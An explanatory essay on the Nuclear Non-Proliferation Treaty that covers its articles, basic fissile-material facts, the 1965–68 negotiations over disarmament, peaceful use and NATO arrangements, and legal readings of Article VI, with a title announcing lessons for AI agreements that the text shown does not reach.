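# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: its bargain, the disputes over disarmament and peaceful nuclear use, and what they imply for AI agreements

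## What the treaty says and who gave up what

Most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970 for an initial twenty-five years. In 1995 its parties made it permanent. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, and all other parties, the non-nuclear-weapon states, promise never to acquire any. All parties undertake to negotiate on disarmament and have a right to civilian nuclear technology.

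Many diplomats and scholars read this as a "grand bargain", in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states and access to peaceful technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024) uses that phrase for the treaty as a whole. Diplomats later also described the treaty as having "three pillars": non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. Neither phrase appears in the treaty.

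### Why the same material serves reactors and bombs

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, while in a bomb it grows uncontrolled in an instant. The most important materials for both are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but almost identical chemically, so separating the two, a process called enrichment, is slow and expensive. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 per cent or more. Specialists call uranium at 20 per cent or above "highly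 enriched". This threshold is partly a convention. The same guide cites independent analysis suggesting that some uranium just below it would also work in a weapon, in larger quantities.

Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than the enrichment percentages suggest. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in roughly 143 kilograms of natural uranium, 25 kilograms of reactor fuel at 4 per cent, 5 kilograms at 20 per cent and 1.1 kilograms at 90 per cent. Ignoring losses, a plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, estimates that enriching to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Operators can also reconfigure a commercial fuel plant to make bomb material.

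Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Separating two elements is easier than separating two isotopes of one element, although the radioactivity of spent fuel requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

Sources disagree about how much ordinary power stations add to the risk of proliferation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation plays down their role because plutonium makes up only about 1 per cent of their spent fuel and collecting enough for a bomb (usually taken as eight kilograms) would take a very long time. But the U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, cites a 1960s forecast that by 1985 the world would have about 300 reactors, producing enough plutonium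 for 15 to 20 bombs a day. That works out to about twenty bombs a year from each reactor. Quantity therefore does not look like the obstacle, but a country with a power reactor usually lacks the reprocessing plant it would need to extract the plutonium.

The hardest part of building a bomb is producing the nuclear material. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, notes in his lecture slides that this took more than 90 per cent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, and that most states with enough material could build at least a crude weapon. A government can therefore do most of the work towards a bomb within a civilian fuel industry, perhaps before deciding whether it wants one. Almost every later dispute over the treaty's peaceful-use clause stems from this.

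### The articles in order

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has a preamble and eleven short articles. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the official text online.

**Articles I and II** contain the ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, manufacture "or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so the ban applies even to a device meant for a civil purpose such as digging canals. In compensation, Article V provides that the non-nuclear parties would receive any benefits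 of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost. The treaty does not define "manufacture" and leaves open how close to a finished weapon a state may lawfully come.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty was signed. Five states qualified, the last of them China, which first tested in 1964. A state that first tested after the cut-off cannot qualify.

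**Article III** requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept its safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA, a UN-related body, is older than the treaty. Its statute entered into force in 1957 and, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, gave it the task of spreading the benefits of atomic energy as well as guarding against military use. Under the statute, a state could ask for safeguards on its own activities. The treaty made them compulsory for non-nuclear-weapon states, on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Because the checks track nuclear material, they largely do not cover a team designing a warhead on paper without uranium or plutonium, even though Article II forbids these states to build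 one.

The second paragraph of Article III applies to every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

Article III does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. During the negotiations, other states objected that this would put their civilian industries at a commercial disadvantage. In December 1967 the United States offered to open its own nuclear facilities, except those with "direct national security significance", and Britain made a similar promise. According to the State Department's history, agreements followed with France in 1981 and the Soviet Union in 1985, and the IAEA's board approved one with China in 1988. All these offers were voluntary, and none covered weapons. The Soviet Union and China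 offered only some of their installations.

Under **Article IV**, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". All parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for developing countries. The words "enrichment" and "reprocessing" do not appear in the treaty. The right is not explicitly conditional on Article III, which covers inspections, so lawyers can dispute whether a state keeps it after breaking its safeguards agreement while denying that it wants a weapon.

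**Article VI**, the disarmament clause, is a single sentence. It commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces too. Summaries often assign this duty only to the five nuclear-weapon states. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, for instance, describes disarmament as what the five commit to while the others forgo the bomb. Many governments read the article this way, which makes practical sense because only those five among the parties had nuclear arsenals to negotiate away. How much the article legally requires of them has long been disputed.

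**Article VIII** covers amendment and review. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body. Any one of the five can therefore block changes to the clauses that give them special status. An amendment that passes binds only the states that ratify it. The article also provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, and for further ones at five-year intervals if a majority asked. At these review conferences, all parties try to agree on a common text. The article contains no voting rule for that text, and by custom the conference adopts it only if nobody objects. The largest bloc is usually the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that negotiates together.

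**Article X** allows a party to withdraw if "it decides" that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council and state what the events were. The article has no procedure for overruling the withdrawing state's judgement. Its second paragraph called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The parties extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995.

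### Which duties have a date, a measure or an inspector

The table sorts the main obligations by whether anyone could tell that a party had failed to meet them.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Date | Measurable? | Inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to transfer weapons or help others get them (I) | The five | All other parties | Continuous | Yes for transfers; less clearly for help | No |
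| Not to acquire weapons (II) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | All other parties, including each other | Continuous | Partly: "manufacture" has no definition | Yes, through checks on nuclear material |
| To accept safeguards (III) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | All other parties | Talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the date of joining if later; agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks | Yes | Yes, by the IAEA |
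| To export only under safeguards (III) | All parties | All other parties | Continuous | Yes | In the receiving state |
| To share peaceful technology (IV) | All parties, especially those able to help | All parties, especially developing ones | None | No: "fullest possible" | No |
| To negotiate on disarmament (VI) | All parties | All parties | "At an early date", for ending the arms race | No | No |
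| To give notice before leaving (X) | The departing state | All other parties and the Security Council | Three months | Yes | No |

The treaty's precise duties fall mostly on the states without nuclear weapons, while the duties those states cared most about are vague. A non-nuclear-weapon state that hides a few kilograms of plutonium has broken a rule that inspectors can check. If a nuclear-weapon state holds no disarmament talks for ten years, whether it has breached Article VI depends on how one interprets "good faith". The article sets no warhead numbers and no deadline, and its "strict and effective international control" belongs to a future disarmament treaty that nobody has concluded.

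The non-nuclear states did receive something enforceable in return, because Article II also protects them from one another. A country that fears its neighbour's bomb more than an American or Russian one gains a good deal when the neighbour makes the same promise under the same inspection, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do. Scholars disagree about how far this benefit, rather than the hope of disarmament, explains states' loyalty to the treaty.

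The treaty's text also links the commitments in the "bargain" more loosely than the speeches do. No article makes the renunciation of nuclear weapons in Article II conditional on progress toward disarmament under Article VI. The conditions the drafters did include protect non-proliferation. States have a right to peaceful nuclear use only in conformity with Articles I and II, and nuclear exports require safeguards. No article gives the five nuclear-weapon states permission to keep their weapons permanently, and Article IX defines them as such only "for the purposes of this Treaty". Non-nuclear states also sought guarantees against nuclear attack, but the treaty contains none. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain responded with a separate Security Council resolution and their own declarations.

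### Who is in and who is out

According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined the treaty, more than have ratified any other arms limitation agreement. The total includes 189 of the UN's 193 members; India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The other two parties are the Holy See and Palestine, according to Hiroshima for Peace's survey *Nuclear Non-Proliferation*.

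The total of 191 includes North Korea, which joined in 1985, threatened to withdraw in 1993 and declared in 2003 that it had done so. No party had left before, as the United Nations Secretary-General pointed out in urging North Korea to reconsider. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal took effect, so the UN still lists the 1985 accession and some counts give 190. During the parties' meeting in New York in May 2026, North Korea's UN envoy, Kim Song, said the country would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever" (Blackburn, 2026, *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*, Euronews).

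South Sudan, independent only since 2011, has no nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have tested theirs, and Israel has never confirmed the arsenal that most governments believe it has. Because of the 1967 cut-off, these three could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean disarming first. Besides the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, every nuclear-armed state is outside the treaty or, in North Korea's case, claims to be. But most of the weapons belong to members. The United States and Russia held nearly 90 per cent of the 12,241 warheads that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted in January 2025.

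Iran is still a party to the treaty, though its politicians and press have been debating whether to leave. Asked at a briefing why the country belongs, foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei gave the right to peaceful nuclear energy as one reason, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*. He also said that the United States and its allies had emptied the treaty of its substance, and that other governments should call any member with a nuclear arsenal to account for keeping it.

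## How the 1965–68 negotiations produced one text with several purposes

The treaty grew out of a much smaller proposal. Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted the "Irish resolution" on 4 December 1961. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) describes the Irish plan as a simple exchange of promises in which states with nuclear weapons would not pass them on or help others build them, and states without them would not receive or build them. Articles I and II of the treaty follow the same structure. The Irish plan contained no promise about existing arsenals or about sharing reactors.

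The fear behind it was also narrower than today's. In a lecture on the teaching site Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), Henry Sokolski, an American specialist on proliferation, recalls that experts in the late 1950s worried about American plans to place nuclear weapons with West Germany and other NATO allies, and hardly worried about nuclear materials and equipment reaching countries such as North Korea or Iran. The weapons would be under "dual key" control, meaning both the United States and the host country would have to consent before anyone fired them.

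After China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, governments feared that India and Japan might also build weapons. The United States put a draft treaty before the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva in August 1965. The Soviet Union, which co-chaired the committee with the United States, produced a rival draft in September. In November the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which the committee's eight non-aligned members had sponsored. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the Geneva talks, organises his history, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), around the resolution's five principles. The treaty should have no loopholes through which weapons could spread, directly or indirectly. It should embody an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and especially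 nuclear disarmament. Its provisions should be workable. Groups of states should remain free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions.

The resolution did not settle what would count as balance. In 1965 India and Sweden had already called for the most demanding package, which tied non-proliferation to security assurances, a freeze on making nuclear weapons, a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to producing fissile material for military use. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a separate non-proliferation treaty. According to Shaker, they argued that linking it to other measures would bring every existing disagreement about those measures into the talks.

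### The compromise over NATO's weapons

Before the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on a text, they had to settle a dispute over Washington's proposed Multilateral Force, a jointly owned and crewed NATO fleet of twenty or more surface ships carrying nuclear missiles. The Kennedy administration saw it as a way to give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without weapons of its own. The Soviet Union and almost all European governments disliked the plan because it might give the Germans too large a part. Harries dates the bargain that ended the dispute to late 1966. The Americans gave up the fleet, and NATO kept its existing nuclear arrangements. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2000) lists an American memorandum of 30 September 1966 on changes that the Soviets had made to a working draft to meet US objections.

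Under those existing arrangements, the United States stored nuclear weapons in West Germany and kept custody of them, while German forces had the aircraft or missiles to deliver them and trained to do so in a war. The ban on transfers in Articles I and II does not mention American weapons on an ally's soil. Declassified American records in *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute, leave little doubt that Washington wanted this omission. In January 1967 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, assured the West German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. American officials also preferred not to confront the Soviets openly with arrangements aimed at the Soviet bloc.

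The Soviets knew that the treaty did not mention American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. In February 1968 a Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, rejected a proposed American pledge not to attack non-nuclear parties with nuclear weapons, objecting that it would protect West Germany even though American nuclear weapons were based there. Moscow could accept the omission because the treaty ruled out the joint fleet and any independent German bomb.

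Some allies relied on the same omission in the text. Officials of Australia's Atomic Energy Commission told American visitors in April 1968 that their country would not consider signing unless the treaty was interpreted to allow an ally to deploy nuclear weapons there. West Germany asked whether a future European union could inherit the British and French arsenals. The United States said it could, though some German leaders wanted that assurance to be permanent.

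### The drafts of August 1967 and the blank inspection article

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate, identical drafts of the treaty, apparently because the Soviets insisted on equal standing. The preamble expressed a desire to end the manufacture of nuclear weapons and eliminate the stockpiles, but only under a treaty on general and complete disarmament. None of the eight articles required any country to disarm or to negotiate disarmament. Article IV included the right to peaceful nuclear energy. American negotiators had planned to hold that article back as a later concession, but the Soviets persuaded them to include it from the start.

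Article III, on inspection, was blank. Five non-nuclear members of NATO already accepted inspection by Euratom, the Western European atomic energy community, and feared that the IAEA would displace it. The Soviet Union regarded Euratom's checks as self-inspection by American allies. On 1 September the chief Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise, according to an internal history declassified by the U.S. State Department (2018). The proposal would let states conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", and the final treaty kept its timetable for doing so.

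The West Germans objected that the phrase did not clearly cover Euratom, a supranational body. Italy wanted a deadline of five years instead of about two, and feared that IAEA inspection would begin automatically if Euratom missed it. Canada was willing to drop its complaint about unequal treatment if the United States and Britain publicly accepted inspection of their own civilian plants. This condition was one source of the voluntary offers the two governments made that December. George Bunn, an American negotiator, agreed with his Soviet counterparts that the article could only state general principles and that later talks with the IAEA would settle the exact terms. The United States presented a revised text in November, and the last Soviet approval arrived on the morning of 18 January 1968, a few hours before the committee reconvened.

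### What the other states asked for

The August drafts gave the rest of the committee a specific text to amend. Mexico was the first of the governments that wanted substantial changes to act. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, formally presented four articles on 19 September 1967. The table compares the main demands with the result.

| Subject | What other states asked for | What one or both superpowers refused | What the final text provides |
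|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament (VI) | India and Sweden: a package of specific measures. Romania: a duty to adopt specific measures. Mexico: talks "with all speed and perseverance" on a list | A list of measures in an article; a duty to reach agreement; a deadline | Negotiations "in good faith" on "effective measures"; "at an early date" for ending the arms race |
| Peaceful technology (IV) | Mexico: a "duty" of capable states to contribute | The word "duty" | States undertake to "facilitate" exchange and to co-operate |
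| Peaceful explosions (V) | Brazil: freedom to make its own devices. India: one rule for all states | Both | Access to the benefits, with no right to make the devices |
| Duration (X) | West Germany: a much shorter term. Italy: a limited one | A short term | Twenty-five years, then a conference on extension |
| Review (VIII) | Japan, Italy, Sweden and Romania: regular conferences | At first, the Soviets refused more than one | One after five years, and more if a majority asks |
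| Withdrawal (X) | Sweden: lack of disarmament as an explicit ground | That ground | "Extraordinary events", as the departing state judges them |

**Disarmament.** Castañeda did not expect the nuclear powers to promise particular reductions. He told the committee that writing those into the treaty would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty", and he called his own clause an "imperfect obligation". His draft was still stronger than the resulting article. It bound each nuclear-weapon state and listed what was to be negotiated: a ban on all tests, an end to manufacture, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the elimination of weapons and their means of delivery.

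*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) publishes unusually frank American records of what happened to the Mexican draft. The US agency preferred to confine disarmament to the preamble, since an article would "inevitably involve the verification issue". When the American delegation in Geneva analysed the draft on 28 September, it disliked the phrase "all speed" because it "might make it possible at review conferences to charge nuclear powers with failure". Roshchin was more relaxed. On 2 October he told his American counterpart, Adrian Fisher, that "we will be negotiating here for many years" and that saying so in the treaty would do no harm.

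The two delegations then each gave up wording the other opposed. The Americans would not endorse "nuclear disarmament" unless general disarmament came with it because, as Burr explains, NATO relied on nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet conventional forces. A Soviet delegate suggested dropping the word "nuclear". The Americans also wanted a reference to verification, but the Soviets replied that it would arouse suspicion when the purpose of the article was "to make points" with non-nuclear states. Washington settled for "effective measures", which its officials understood to cover verification. The duty also came to apply to each of the parties, not only to each nuclear-weapon state.

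In February 1968 Sweden's Alva Myrdal told the committee that the obligations on the nuclear-weapon states were now considerably weaker. She conceded that a duty to reach agreements was hardly feasible in law and that a list of measures would be counterproductive. Her amendments restored the word "nuclear" and added "at an early date". The State Department welcomed their "moderation and reasonableness" and told its delegation that the main objective in accepting them was to win non-aligned support. The Soviets agreed on 10 March, and the next day the superpowers submitted their first joint draft.

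These records are all American, including the notes of Soviet remarks. They still establish that the American side believed it had conceded an undertaking to negotiate, worded to make failure hard to prove. American officials thought there were real measures to negotiate, since a test ban and a halt to producing fissile material were already on their agenda. But they resisted any wording that tied the treaty's success to achieving either.

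Mexico's text on peaceful use, which the U.S. State Department received on 18 September 1967, affirmed the "inalienable right" to nuclear energy in words close to the August draft's. It added a "duty" for capable states to contribute to other countries' programmes. Fisher and Roshchin agreed at their first full discussion that the word "duty" was unacceptable. Over lunch in October, Castañeda proposed that states in a position to help "shall contribute". Fisher insisted on including "cooperate", and Castañeda did not object. The word "facilitate" came from a Nigerian proposal.

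Mexico raised the subject again at the General Assembly in May 1968, and this time the Americans had to give way. Shaker records that the superpowers revised Article IV on 31 May to meet the needs of developing countries. Mexico's draft the previous year had covered only the exchange of information, whereas the final article also covers equipment and materials. The same Mexican amendments would have required talks on halting the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. The State Department objected that verifying a halt would mean "standing guard over every weapon", and the requirement was left out of Article VI.

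No government secured a definition of which nuclear activities the right covered. The United States publicly treated reprocessing as a peaceful use if inspectors had access, while it worked with European allies to restrict exports of enrichment centrifuges. Two days before the Assembly's vote, Secretary of State Dean Rusk received a study in which the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned that parties could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy", with civilian programmes so advanced that they could quickly assemble and detonate a bomb.

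Peaceful nuclear explosions were a separate dispute. Alfonso Garcia Robles, a senior Mexican diplomat, reported that Argentina and Brazil recognised the treaty's value but would not support a text that forbade them nuclear devices for peaceful use. The Americans held that such a device was no different from a weapon, which is why Article V offers other states the benefits of peaceful explosions but not the devices. Neither superpower was enthusiastic about the article, but Roshchin, the Soviet negotiator, wanted it included because the Mexicans had been helpful.

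**Duration and review.** The United States wanted a permanent treaty, but its own allies were the main opponents. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger of West Germany spoke of his responsibility to younger Germans, and the Italian ambassador compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset". Washington conceded the twenty-five-year term. That was still too long for Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, who objected to renouncing nuclear weapons for that period when he could not know how his region would develop. West Germany also worried that the treaty might outlast the North Atlantic Treaty and leave the country with neither an American guarantee nor a bomb of its own. When the treaty opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson publicly reaffirmed America's mutual defence commitments.

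Harries calls the fixed term a "political pressure valve", because it let governments present their sacrifice as at least partly conditional. The review conferences had a similar function. According to a British brief for talks with the West Germans, the conferences would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear" states if disarmament stalled. An amendment extended the reviews to the purposes of the preamble, which still contained the longer list of disarmament aims. But the negotiators gave the conferences no power to penalise anyone. Myrdal asked in the committee what should follow if the parties reached an unsatisfactory verdict, but the treaty provided only for another conference.

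In 1967, Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested a stronger arrangement in which non-nuclear states would renounce nuclear weapons unless the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament and on protecting non-nuclear states from nuclear attack. Fisher saw the proposal as a competitor to the treaty and suspected that Italy was looking for a way to drop the treaty. The final text included no such condition.

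### The vote and the reasons governments gave

The General Assembly reopened its session on 24 April 1968. The United States planned to keep "near-nuclear" states such as India from influencing the large majority, which had no prospect of building a bomb and stood to gain security. The sponsors revised their resolution twice, changing "endorses" the treaty to "commends" it. According to the United Nations record, this matched the Assembly's earlier wording on the Outer Space Treaty. On 31 May the superpowers also changed the treaty, naming the three governments that would keep its official copies and requiring ratification by those three and forty others before it took effect.

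On 12 June the Assembly approved the resolution by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and France, India, Brazil, Argentina and Burma were among those that abstained. Voting in favour did not commit a state to join, and Israel, which voted yes, has never signed. More than fifty states signed on 1 July, but India, Pakistan, West Germany, Japan, Italy, Brazil and Mexico did not.

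Governments that supported the treaty gave different accounts of its purpose. American officials presented it as a barrier against nuclear war. They judged that Moscow had first treated it as a measure against West Germany and later, after the Chinese tests and the 1967 Middle East war, as protection against proliferation more widely. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told Foster that the "treaty should lead to disarmament rather than just a weapons freeze". In 1968 Willy Brandt, who signed for West Germany as chancellor the following year, described it as a potential instrument of disarmament and peace. Franz Josef Strauss, then his coalition colleague, called it a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Some Italian officials thought that permanently giving up nuclear weapons meant permanent second-class status.

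The states that stayed out also had more than one reason. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the Canadians that India had to keep its nuclear option open because of China and Pakistan, but Indian diplomats in Geneva spoke mainly of balance and disarmament. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Brazil's ambassador said the treaty would put his country "under a technological freeze for 25 years". Israel's foreign minister wrote that the treaty could not assure his government that its neighbours would never obtain nuclear weapons. Israel's ambassador in Washington wanted the Arab states to remain unsure whether Israel had the bomb. France publicly denounced the treaty as a sham but privately assured the Soviets that it would encourage West Germany to sign.

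Harries notes that some states that objected to the lack of disarmament also privately wanted to keep a weapons option. India is the clearest case, since it demanded a freeze by the nuclear powers while moving towards a bomb. This does not mean every state's complaint was insincere. Japan had renounced nuclear weapons and still pressed for disarmament language, and Mexico had just led the negotiation of a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. The Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* describes how Mexican diplomats used that regional treaty to gain leverage in the global talks.

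### Which gaps were deliberate

Two ideas help describe an agreement between parties with such different reasons. Constructive ambiguity is deliberately open wording that lets parties with different aims accept the same text. An "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is one whose parties accept a result without agreeing on the theory that would justify it. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges and citizens who can settle a case while disagreeing about first principles. An agreement can have either feature without the other, because ambiguity concerns what the words mean and Sunstein's idea concerns why people accept them.

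The term "constructive ambiguity" best describes the treaty's treatment of NATO. Both superpowers knew that there were American nuclear weapons in West Germany and that the text did not mention them, and each preferred to leave the matter out rather than fight over it. The inspection article is a milder case, because its drafters knew they were postponing a decision on the relationship between Euratom and the IAEA. In Article VI, the phrase "effective measures" allowed the Americans to interpret the text as covering verification while the Soviets avoided the word.

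The disarmament duty is vague mostly because the states that wanted specific commitments lost the argument. India, Sweden and Romania asked for such commitments, the superpowers refused, and most of the states that had asked accepted the weaker clause because they wanted the treaty. The same is true of the "duty" to share technology and of Sweden's proposed ground for withdrawal. Neither side misunderstood the other, and calling these gaps ambiguous would wrongly suggest that both had left the answer open, although the meaning of "good faith" did remain open.

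The Americans knew that a country could come close to building a bomb under Article IV's right to peaceful nuclear energy. They did not write a limit into the article, but they kept restricting nuclear exports. The records do not show whether they left out enrichment and reprocessing as a tactic or because industrial allies such as West Germany and Italy opposed any restriction. The second explanation assumes less planning, and those allies' votes mattered.

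Sunstein's idea describes Articles I and II well. The Soviet Union worried about Germany, the United States about a world with many nuclear powers, and smaller states about their neighbours, but they could all agree to forbid the same acts. Article VI is almost the reverse. Most governments professed the same principle, that nuclear weapons should eventually be eliminated, but could not agree on any act it required. Neither idea accounts for the assurances outside the text. West Germany and Japan had American protection as well as the treaty, and an agreement on wording alone probably would not have satisfied them.

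### Four accounts of the treaty's purpose

The drafting record does not support the best-known account of the treaty, which treats its three pillars as equal. The superpowers had a text on non-proliferation and peaceful use before they had any article on disarmament. In the final months, Shaker reports, they categorically refused changes to Articles I, II and III while accepting small ones elsewhere. All three pillars did have strong advocates in the negotiations, and Harries doubts that enough non-nuclear states would have signed without Article VI.

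Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and former diplomat, argues that non-proliferation was the treaty's core aim and that the negotiators attached lesser promises to it. His strongest evidence is that states tried to make non-proliferation depend on a package of disarmament measures and failed. Harries accepts this point, and Shaker, whose sympathies lay more with the non-aligned, also calls non-proliferation the treaty's *raison d'être*. But a lesser promise can still be a condition of getting a treaty at all. Foster told the committee in March 1968 that everyone agreed the treaty should be a step towards nuclear disarmament. Britain's minister Fred Mulley went further, saying that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last".

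Sokolski argues that describing the treaty in terms of pillars obscures a conflict between two worries: catalytic war, in which a small state's nuclear weapons draw the great powers into fighting each other, and the nuclear competition among states that already had the bomb. These worries call for different treaties. Each state that renounces nuclear weapons reduces the danger of catalytic war, whatever the great powers do with their arsenals. But renunciation by other states doesn't address the main source of the arms race, so those states have reason to ask for something in return. The first worry led to the Irish resolution, and the second is visible in the demands of 1965. The final text includes both without ranking them. Sokolski's account leaves out status and industry, which mattered as much to Italy, West Germany and Brazil.

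The historian Jonathan Hunt argues that the treaty set up a hierarchy, but that the have-nots managed to write some of their preferences into it. The history of Article VI supports this view. Mexico supplied the phrase "good faith" and Sweden "at an early date", while the superpowers decided what else could stay. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, likewise treats the final text as largely the product of American-Soviet talks. Some scholars go further and see the superpowers as colluding to keep the others down. Hunt's division between haves and have-nots is less convincing, since wealthy allies of the United States influenced the text at least as much as the non-aligned states did. They protected NATO's arrangements, shaped the inspection article around Euratom and obtained the twenty-five-year term. When the West German defence minister raised his government's remaining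 difficulties with the treaty in July 1968, Johnson replied that he had understood the Germans had practically written it.

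## The disarmament clause and what it requires

The Americans who negotiated Article VI wanted wording that would make a failure to comply hard to prove, and lawyers have argued over its forty-eight words ever since. They disagree most about whether the parties promised only to try to negotiate disarmament or also promised to achieve it.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The table sets a narrow reading of each phrase beside a demanding one. Few lawyers hold every position in either column.

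| Wording | Narrow reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" | All parties owe the same duty, armed or not | All owe it, but most of the work falls to the five with arsenals |
| "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" | A sincere effort to negotiate, which may fail | Meaningful talks or, in the International Court of Justice's view, talks that reach a conclusion |
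| "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" | The only goal with a time limit, and largely met after the Cold War | Unmet while states enlarge or improve their arsenals |
| "and to nuclear disarmament" | No date; the last weapons go only with general disarmament | A separate goal that need not wait |
| "and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament" | A duty that critics of the five also neglect | A parallel goal, not a precondition |

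Some accounts of the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion also assign the duty to the five nuclear-weapon states alone. In a debate in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1996), one speaker said the Court had found an obligation "on nuclear weapons states", although the Court had included all 182 states then in the treaty. Christopher Ford, an American lawyer who regards non-proliferation as the treaty's core, emphasises that the duty is this broad. Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that if the United States breaks the article by not negotiating, so do most other parties, since few of them have tried to negotiate general disarmament with anyone. He adds that a duty to end arms races includes a duty to stop new ones, and so to act against North Korea's and Iran's nuclear programmes. His argument counters the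 view that the article binds only five states, but it is weaker as a defence of those five, because one party's neglect does not excuse another's. Ford himself sees little use in states without nuclear weapons negotiating with each other to abolish them.

Most of the dispute is about the verb "pursue". Articles I and II forbid acts in plain terms, and Ford infers that drafters who wanted the parties to conclude agreements would have written "shall conclude". A state can seek talks honestly and still fail because its rivals refuse, so in his view failure alone does not prove a breach. In *Ford Responds to David Lowry* (2010), he went further and denied that Article VI even makes negotiations "required", because states must only pursue them.

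The article calls for a "treaty" only on general disarmament. For the arms race and nuclear disarmament it calls for "effective measures", which Ford takes to include unilateral cuts and informal understandings. He acknowledges the odd result that a government that keeps seeking talks during an arms race could be complying, while one that ended the race without negotiating might technically not be.

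The phrase "at an early date", which Sweden added in 1968, applies grammatically only to ending the arms race. The Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* notes that people expected progress towards the article's goals as security conditions allowed. On any ordinary reading, an early date after 1968 passed decades ago, so the remaining question is whether the race stopped. A published reply to Ford, *The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), holds that the race had stopped by the time of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. If states are now starting another race, the duty to end it applies again.

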